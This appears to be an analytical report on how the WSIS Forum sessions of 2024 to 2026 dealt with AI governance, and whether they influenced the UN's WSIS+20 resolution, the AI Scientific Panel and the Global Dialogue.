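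In 2019, when the head of Poland's telecoms regulator was asked about AI and other technologies, he talked about networks, the area he had power over. In 2025, regulators described this limit on their powers as a problem in itself.

They proposed several ways to deal with it:

- Governments should update regulators' legal mandates.
- Telecoms regulators should make formal agreements with the authorities for finance, health, data protection and competition, since an AI system used in a bank or a hospital falls under more than one of them.
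- Regulators should make more use of sandboxes, in which a company tests a new product under supervision before the ordinary rules apply in full.
- Laws should set goals such as competition and consumer trust, so that they do not go out of date with each technology.

The last proposal involves a trade-off, because a law built on broad goals lasts longer but leaves more to the judgment of the regulator, who needs expertise to apply it. The participants acknowledged lacking some of that expertise and listed data analytics, foresight and behavioural economics among the skills to develop. Their diagnosis is believable because it includes this admission, although regulators have an interest in asking for wider powers.

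The roundtable's one concrete use was to provide comments for the first official draft of the GSR-25 Best Practice Guidelines, which the ITU's yearly symposium for regulators produces. The ITU's summary calls the guidelines "the world's regulatory blueprint", although no regulator has to follow them.

### The Leaders TalkX panels

None of the 13 Leaders TalkX sessions in 2025 had AI in its title. The closest was probably *Moral pixels: painting an ethical landscape in the information society*. Speakers still raised the subject, including on the first panel.

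Andorra's minister for digital transformation, Marc Rossell, said that his government was promoting "the responsible development of artificial intelligence" by creating a Data Intelligence Agency. The agency is part of a national digital strategy that runs to 2030 and also includes a cybersecurity agency and a centre for digital skills. Rossell said the agency would ensure that data are managed ethically and securely. The Swiss had asked for this kind of institution a year earlier, but his speech included no budget for it and no rules for AI systems themselves. Rossell also argued that Andorra's size allows it to try out technology quickly. This is compatible with the Swiss worry about small states, because a small country can change its own administration fast and still have too few diplomats to influence other countries' rules.

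The notes printed under the name of Mozambique's minister, Americo Muchanga, list cheaper networks, mobile money and cybersecurity under "emerging digital trends", with no mention of AI. By his figures, 73% of people cannot afford a device or data, 48% can read and write, and 60% have electricity. Muchanga wanted the ITU to help lower the cost of a device to $20 and to broker deals for 200 towers by 2028. A government in this position may reasonably put electricity and telephones ahead of AI governance.

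The moderator, Amrita Choudhury, reported that AI could help countries with gaps in infrastructure but also brought risks that needed "urgent focus". She added that technology was moving faster than regulation and that the WSIS mandate should become more measurable.

### What the South African chair added

In his Chair's Summary, Malatsi repeated much of the Swiss diagnosis. He wrote that many developing countries remain "on the sidelines" of new technology because they lack skills, local data and infrastructure, and that they should contribute to AI and benefit from it on an equal footing. His proposals included training, dialogue about governance and work on standards, all through WSIS.

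Malatsi also took up Choudhury's point about measurability. The summary calls for a monitoring system and clear targets for the Action Lines, which the Swiss text does not. Targets could help because almost any project counts as progress under the present wording of C4 or C10. One target might be the number of countries whose regulators have legal authority over AI. He did not propose a specific target or say which body would check the results.

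Malatsi gave a weaker version of the Swiss warning about governance inflation. He also saw the two forums as convergence points, but justified this by the needs of local authorities rather than the limited staff of small states.

The youth track, which had 280 participants, produced some of the more concrete proposals in the summary, including ethical audits of technology, a permanent training programme in AI and green technology, and a fund for community projects. The summary gives no amount or donor for the fund.

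### Rights, health and public services in the workshops

The organisers' session titles and advance descriptions show what they wanted to discuss, and in some cases how a subject developed over several years. Globethics, an organisation for ethics in higher education, for example, held a workshop on data ethics in 2023 and launched a book on the subject with 45 contributors. Its 2024 session was about inclusive AI and dialogue between cultures and generations. By July 2025 it had moved from ethical reflection towards the instruments that might protect people, with a session titled *International Artificial Intelligence Frameworks for Safeguarding Human Rights and Dignity*.

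That week, the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments, ran a related session on technical standards with the ITU and the UN human rights office, titled *Embedding Human Rights in AI Standards: From Principles to Practice*. IEEE had used almost the same subtitle in 2019, which suggests the organisers thought the principles had still not been put into practice. Standards are a plausible way to do this because engineers consult them while designing a product, whereas courts usually become involved after someone has been harmed.

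The World Health Organization and the ITU held a meeting on digital health "in the age of AI" on 7 July 2025. Their description of the meeting starts from the World Health Assembly's decision in May to extend the global strategy on digital health to 2027 and renew it for 2028 to 2033. The Forum could help to explain that strategy, but health ministries had already settled its dates at the Assembly.

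Two series of workshops on AI in developing countries suggest different ways of building it. UNDP's Egyptian office covered AI for the SDGs across the Arab region in 2024, then narrowed the subject in 2025 to partnerships between governments and companies to bring AI into public services. Kenya's mission in Geneva and DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats, asked in 2024 how African knowledge could inspire the development and governance of AI. In 2025 they joined Microsoft and the Indian organisation IT for Change for a session on "bottom-up AI in the Global South".

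The partnership model is probably faster, since a company can supply a working system, but the government may then depend on that company to change the system and to access its own data. Building from local data and knowledge gives communities more control, but it needs the skills and institutions that both chairs found missing. A country could combine the two, for example by buying a system on condition that local staff learn to maintain it.

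Open disagreement is easier to find in these workshop descriptions than in the ministers' summaries. For a session in May 2024, organisers including Indonesia's ICT Watch complained that AI was reaching the Global South without the "consent or participation" of most people there. Two days later the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, objected to a "narrative" that blames technology and its makers for inequality and job losses. In 2025 Microsoft and the ICT4D Collective, which works on technology for development, wrote that the digital communities around the UN seemed unlikely to deliver the SDGs by 2030.

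### Commitments and appeals

Few of the promises and requests from the 2024 and 2025 events both concern AI and include money or a deadline. The table lists the most specific ones from the ITU's accounts and programmes.

| Item | Money or date | Is it about AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Partner2Connect, the ITU's pledging scheme for connectivity (2024) | Past half of its $100 billion goal | No |
| Online courses for designers of government services (2024) | Seven courses launched | No |
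| UNESCO survey on the use of AI by judges, prosecutors and lawyers (2024) | Launched on 29 May 2024 | Yes |
| Andorra's Data Intelligence Agency (2025) | Part of a strategy to 2030; no budget in the speech | Partly |
| Mozambique's training for 100,000 rural young people and women (2025) | By 2027 | No, it covers e-commerce and farm technology |
| ITU coordination on AI and other technologies (2025) | None | Partly |
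| Youth fund for community projects (2025) | None | No, it covers community projects, open data and digital inclusion |

The large sums and firm dates are mostly for connectivity and basic skills, which help countries to use AI later but do not govern it. The one item wholly about AI is a survey from which UNESCO can learn how courts use these systems, and any rules are left to governments. Some of the dated promises were also conditional. Mozambique offered to build 50 towers and train 10,000 people by the December review, but this depended partly on $50 million that it had yet to secure from the African Development Bank.

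## Did the Forum's sessions influence decisions on AI?

The Forum probably had little influence on what governments decided about AI. The only documented route from the event to a negotiated decision is a short letter, *Submission of the Chair's Summary of the WSIS+20 High-Level Event* (Malatsi, 2025). Malatsi sent it on 26 August 2025, with his summary of that July's event, to Philemon Yang, then President of the UN General Assembly, for the twenty-year review of WSIS. The letter contains no requests of its own, so any influence it had must have come from the attached summary.

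In the preamble of the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), resolution 80/173, member states write that they are building on the July event. They also list the Internet Governance Forum in Norway, a report by the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), UNESCO's consultations and other inputs. A similar sentence appears in the ITU's copy of the review's first full draft, *Zero Draft of the WSIS+20 Outcome Document* (2025). That draft came out within days of the letter, so the drafters very likely knew about the Forum independently of Malatsi.

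A more informative test is to look for the ministers' and the chair's July requests in the resolution's 127 paragraphs. A match alone would not show influence, since others may have made the same requests, or made them earlier. Two documents help to check whether they did. The diplomats leading the review issued the United Nations' *WSIS+20 Review Elements Paper* (2025), an outline of the review's likely contents, on 20 June, seventeen days before the Forum opened. *Stakeholder Positions on WSIS+20 Elements Paper* (2025), by the civil society organisation Global Partners Digital, compares 31 responses to that outline from governments, UN bodies, companies and others.

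### Four requests and the final text

| Request at the 2025 Forum | Paragraphs | Did member states grant it? | Who else asked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yearly Forum after 2025 | 110 | Yes | Many respondents saw the Forum as a central mechanism |
| Alignment of the Global Digital Compact with WSIS | 104, 106, 120, 122 | In a weaker form | The Elements Paper, developing countries and many others |
| A coordinating role for the ITU on new technologies | 67, 107, 109, 121 | No; the text is silent on this role | No one in the comparison |
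| AI capacity building for developing countries | 85, 86 | Partly, with no new money | The Elements Paper and developing countries |

Member states agreed in a single sentence to keep holding the Forum every year, but they described it more modestly as negotiations went on. In the zero draft, the Forum was "a central platform" whose work included a yearly review of the Action Lines. The version that the UN General Assembly adopted describes it as "an important platform" for sharing information and good practice, and omits the yearly review. Keeping the Forum yearly was also the easy choice, since it already was. By contrast, member states made the Internet Governance Forum permanent and promised it staff and resources.

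The disagreement over the Compact was about whether it should adapt to WSIS or WSIS should adapt to it. Ministers wanted the Compact to align with WSIS, according to the ITU's summary of their roundtable. The Elements Paper had already called the review a "key opportunity" to align the two. Two weeks after the Forum, the Group of 77 and China (2025), the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, asked for alignment "within the WSIS framework". Global Partners Digital reported that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies preferred to keep the processes distinct but complementary.

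The zero draft was close to the ministers' position, asking for a road map to "integrate" the Compact's commitments into the WSIS architecture. In the final text, the road map should only "strengthen coherence" between the two. Ministers got the cooperation they wanted, but not the ranking of one process above the other.

The Forum's requests and the UN General Assembly's resolution differ most on the ITU's role. In the resolution, member states commend the ITU for its database of WSIS projects and its prizes, acknowledge its work in establishing the Forum, and invite it to form a task force on financing. They also keep it as secretariat of the UN Group on the Information Society, which UN agencies use to coordinate their digital work and whose chair rotates every year. No paragraph gives the ITU a coordinating role on AI or other new technologies. On coordination across the UN, member states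 note the existence of the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Global Partners Digital lists no respondent who asked for the wider ITU role, although the ITU was one of the 31 respondents.

AI capacity building has a longer history in the drafts. According to the Chair's Summary published by the ITU, ministers in July stressed skills, infrastructure investment and shared knowledge. The United Nations' Elements Paper had already listed computing power, good data, research partnerships and training for civil servants and regulators. The zero draft then asked the Secretary-General to set up an AI research programme and a fellowship for government officials, both mainly for developing countries. Neither earlier document had proposed a fellowship, so that idea probably came from elsewhere.

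In paragraph 86 of the final text, member states ask the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, a body of UN agencies, to map the training that the UN already offers, identify gaps and address them, partly through a fellowship and research programmes. Paragraph 85 encourages partnerships to widen access to open models, training data and computing power. Neither paragraph provides funding.

In the WSIS+20 negotiations, the Group of 77 sought stronger commitments on AI capacity and technology transfer, while the EU and others wanted to keep WSIS technology-neutral and leave AI governance to the approach in the Global Digital Compact, according to Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025). The United States opposed new financing mechanisms. CADE, a project for civil society groups in digital policy, reports in *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* that some states worried the fellowship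 and research programmes would duplicate existing work. The Group of 77 and China had also wanted the text to recognise a Global Fund on AI as a suitable way to pay for capacity building, but the resolution does not mention such a fund.

Member states also left the Action Lines unchanged, although Cuba, India, Togo and others had wanted new lines or stronger treatment of AI. The other two AI paragraphs, 84 and 87, take note of decisions made elsewhere. None of the four paragraphs sets a rule for companies or governments that build or use AI.

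Three of the Forum's four requests therefore appear at least partly in the resolution, but each had other supporters, and two had been published before the Forum met. Member states did not take up the fourth request, about the ITU and new technologies, which seems particular to the Forum. Ministers may still have given their diplomats firmer instructions after returning from Geneva, but there would be no public record of this.

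### Where the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue came from

The Global Digital Compact led to two new UN bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess the evidence on what AI can do and what harm it may cause. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies, academics and civil society discuss how to govern AI. UN members agreed to create both bodies in September 2024, then spent several months in New York negotiating their terms, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

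The timing makes it unlikely that the 2025 Forum had much influence on the terms of reference. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) records that member states held consultations on 17 January and 19 February 2025, with a separate one for other groups on 18 February. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), dated six days after the Forum closed, was already the fourth revision and limited both bodies to non-military AI. Member states adopted the final terms on 26 August in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Malatsi's letter bears the same date, so it came too late to affect them. The Dialogue formally launched on 25 September, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*.

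None of these steps went through the Forum. Delegates in Geneva could have discussed the draft terms in July 2025, but the decision to create the bodies was already more than nine months old.

The 2024 Forum had a better chance of influencing decisions because it met four months before UN members adopted the Compact. Its Swiss chair had warned about too many AI processes and recommended using the existing ones, but governments went on to create two more. They did decide that the Dialogue should meet on the margins of existing UN conferences, which saves small delegations some travel. That fits the Swiss concern, but governments may have chosen it because it is cheaper.

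### Geneva in July 2026

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The organisers expected about 1,500 delegates, according to *首届全球人工智能治理对话在日内瓦举行* (2026), a report on the Chinese business news site 每经网. The report lists four themes: AI's opportunities and effects, capacity building and AI divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and human oversight.

The Scientific Panel presented its first report, which its 40 members had completed in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). IISD reported that the experts warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. UN Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his priorities.

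Song Haitao, a member of the Panel who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, said that countries of the global South generally lack the capacity to evaluate systems, audit their safety and set standards, because a few countries have most of the infrastructure and the leading models. In his view, AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, have widened the gap, while open-source AI lets countries adapt the technology to local needs. *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua article, reports his remarks and also that the second Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027.

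Xinhua's account of the Dialogue's first meeting describes appeals rather than decisions, so the meeting seems to have resembled a WSIS Forum in this respect. The Inter-Agency Working Group was supposed to report there on AI training and the fellowship, but neither Xinhua nor IISD mentions such a report.

Egypt's communications minister, Raafat Hendy, chaired the WSIS Forum, which ran from 6 to 10 July. Its 12 Leaders TalkX panels took place on 8 and 9 July. Two had AI in their titles, compared with none in 2025, and one of them, *Artificial Intelligence: Policy, Ethics, and Global Cooperation*, was wholly about AI policy. Nandini Chami of IT for Change moderated that panel and wrote its summary, which is in the ITU's collection for that year.

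Chami's summary describes an "agency divide" between countries that can adapt AI to local needs, evaluate its risks and keep some of its value at home, and countries that only use it. She wrote that developing countries should help shape the models, data, standards and markets on which their development will depend. The suggested means included open models, good national datasets, shared facilities for evaluating systems, and national sandboxes for high-risk AI.

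The summary discusses AI agents only briefly, calling their governance a "frontier issue" and warning that agents should not fragment the global Internet. That concern is reasonable, but the summary does not discuss who is responsible when an agent does something harmful, which a government also needs to know. It gives the policy labs of the Internet Governance Forum a role in the debate, which meant that nobody at the WSIS Forum had to propose a rule.

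Speakers on a different panel were more cautious about who should make AI. Oman's representative argued that emerging economies need not compete with developers of the most advanced models, because they can also gain from energy, infrastructure, data and applications. Nele Leosk, drawing on Estonia's experience, observed that most countries buy and use new technology rather than produce it. She wanted them to choose suitable tools and build good data and institutions first. The two positions conflict if "making" AI means training a leading model from scratch, which few countries could afford, but not if it includes adapting an open model to a local language.

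### Is the Forum useful anyway?

Small states perhaps have the best reason to value a meeting that produces no decisions. Adam Caldwell, of Micronesia's telecommunications regulator, told the 2026 Forum that global rules must suit small markets with limited resources, and that such countries need a seat and a voice in digital policy. The Forum gave him a seat alongside regulators from Malaysia, Georgia and Senegal, but it is harder to show that it gave him a voice, because nobody there has to answer a speech or change a text in response. During the review, members of the Group of 77 still complained that governments and companies in the global North increasingly shaped decisions affecting developing countries, according to Global Partners Digital.

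Governments also use the Forum to compare what they have tried. According to the ITU's 2026 collection, Lithuania reported that moving 99 government server rooms into central data centres had cut operating costs by 30%, and that the share of businesses using AI had risen from 4.5% in 2021 to 21.3% in 2025. It presented this as evidence that smaller economies can adopt AI quickly if they build the foundations first. The figures are Lithuania's own and do not show that centralising the server rooms caused the rise in AI use. A poorer country could not easily copy the planned €130 million supercomputing facility, but it could still learn from the order in which Lithuania took its steps.

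The Forum also provides continuity, since officials can return to it every year before the General Assembly's next overall review in 2035. In the New York debate, UNESCO described the Forum and the Action Line road maps as ways to turn high-level commitments into action, according to Digital Watch's *Morning session* (2025). UNESCO co-organises the Forum, so its support is unsurprising. Continuity can also mean repetition. Panellists in 2019 said that vulnerable people should be producers of AI and "not just consumers", and Chami's panel made nearly the same point seven years later.

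Togo criticised the Forum for deciding nothing. In its submission to the review, it suggested making the Forum a decision-making body, as Global Partners Digital noted. This would give ministers' speeches more weight, but governments would then probably want to control the text and limit the role of companies and campaigners. The quarrels over financing and AI that slowed the talks in New York would also arise in Geneva. People whom a negotiation would exclude can at least speak at a non-binding forum.

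The lack of follow-up is a more serious problem, which the Forum could fix without new powers. At the 2026 event Muhammadou Kah, The Gambia's ambassador in Geneva, said that declarations and meetings could not be the main measure of the next decade. He wanted to know whether cooperation closes gaps and improves lives. Tara Harris, who moderated another panel, reported an "implementation gap" between WSIS commitments and results. Global Partners Digital had urged civil society and others to track whether governments deliver on the review.

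In paragraph 113 of the UN General Assembly's resolution, member states ask the agencies in charge of the Action Lines to write road maps with "potential targets, indicators and metrics" and report to the CSTD in 2027. They also ask the Secretary-General for a progress report every two years. Malatsi's summary had called for targets and monitoring, but so had the EU, the United Kingdom, India and the Group of 77. The road maps may show whether an Action Line is making progress, but not necessarily whether a minister kept a promise made on a panel. To track that, the ITU would need to publish a list of promises and check the following year whether they had been kept.

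The EU, Canada and Australia, Japan, the International Chamber of Commerce and Microsoft all opposed repeating AI work already under way in the Compact, UNESCO or the OECD. Their concern had some basis in July 2026, when the Dialogue, AI for Good and the WSIS Forum all discussed AI in the same city in the same week, and both the Dialogue and Chami's panel dealt with the capacity gap. Holding the three events together saves a small delegation two trips. It would help more if the organisers divided the subjects, for example by leaving general principles to the Dialogue and using the Forum for practical matters such as how a telecoms regulator tests an AI system.
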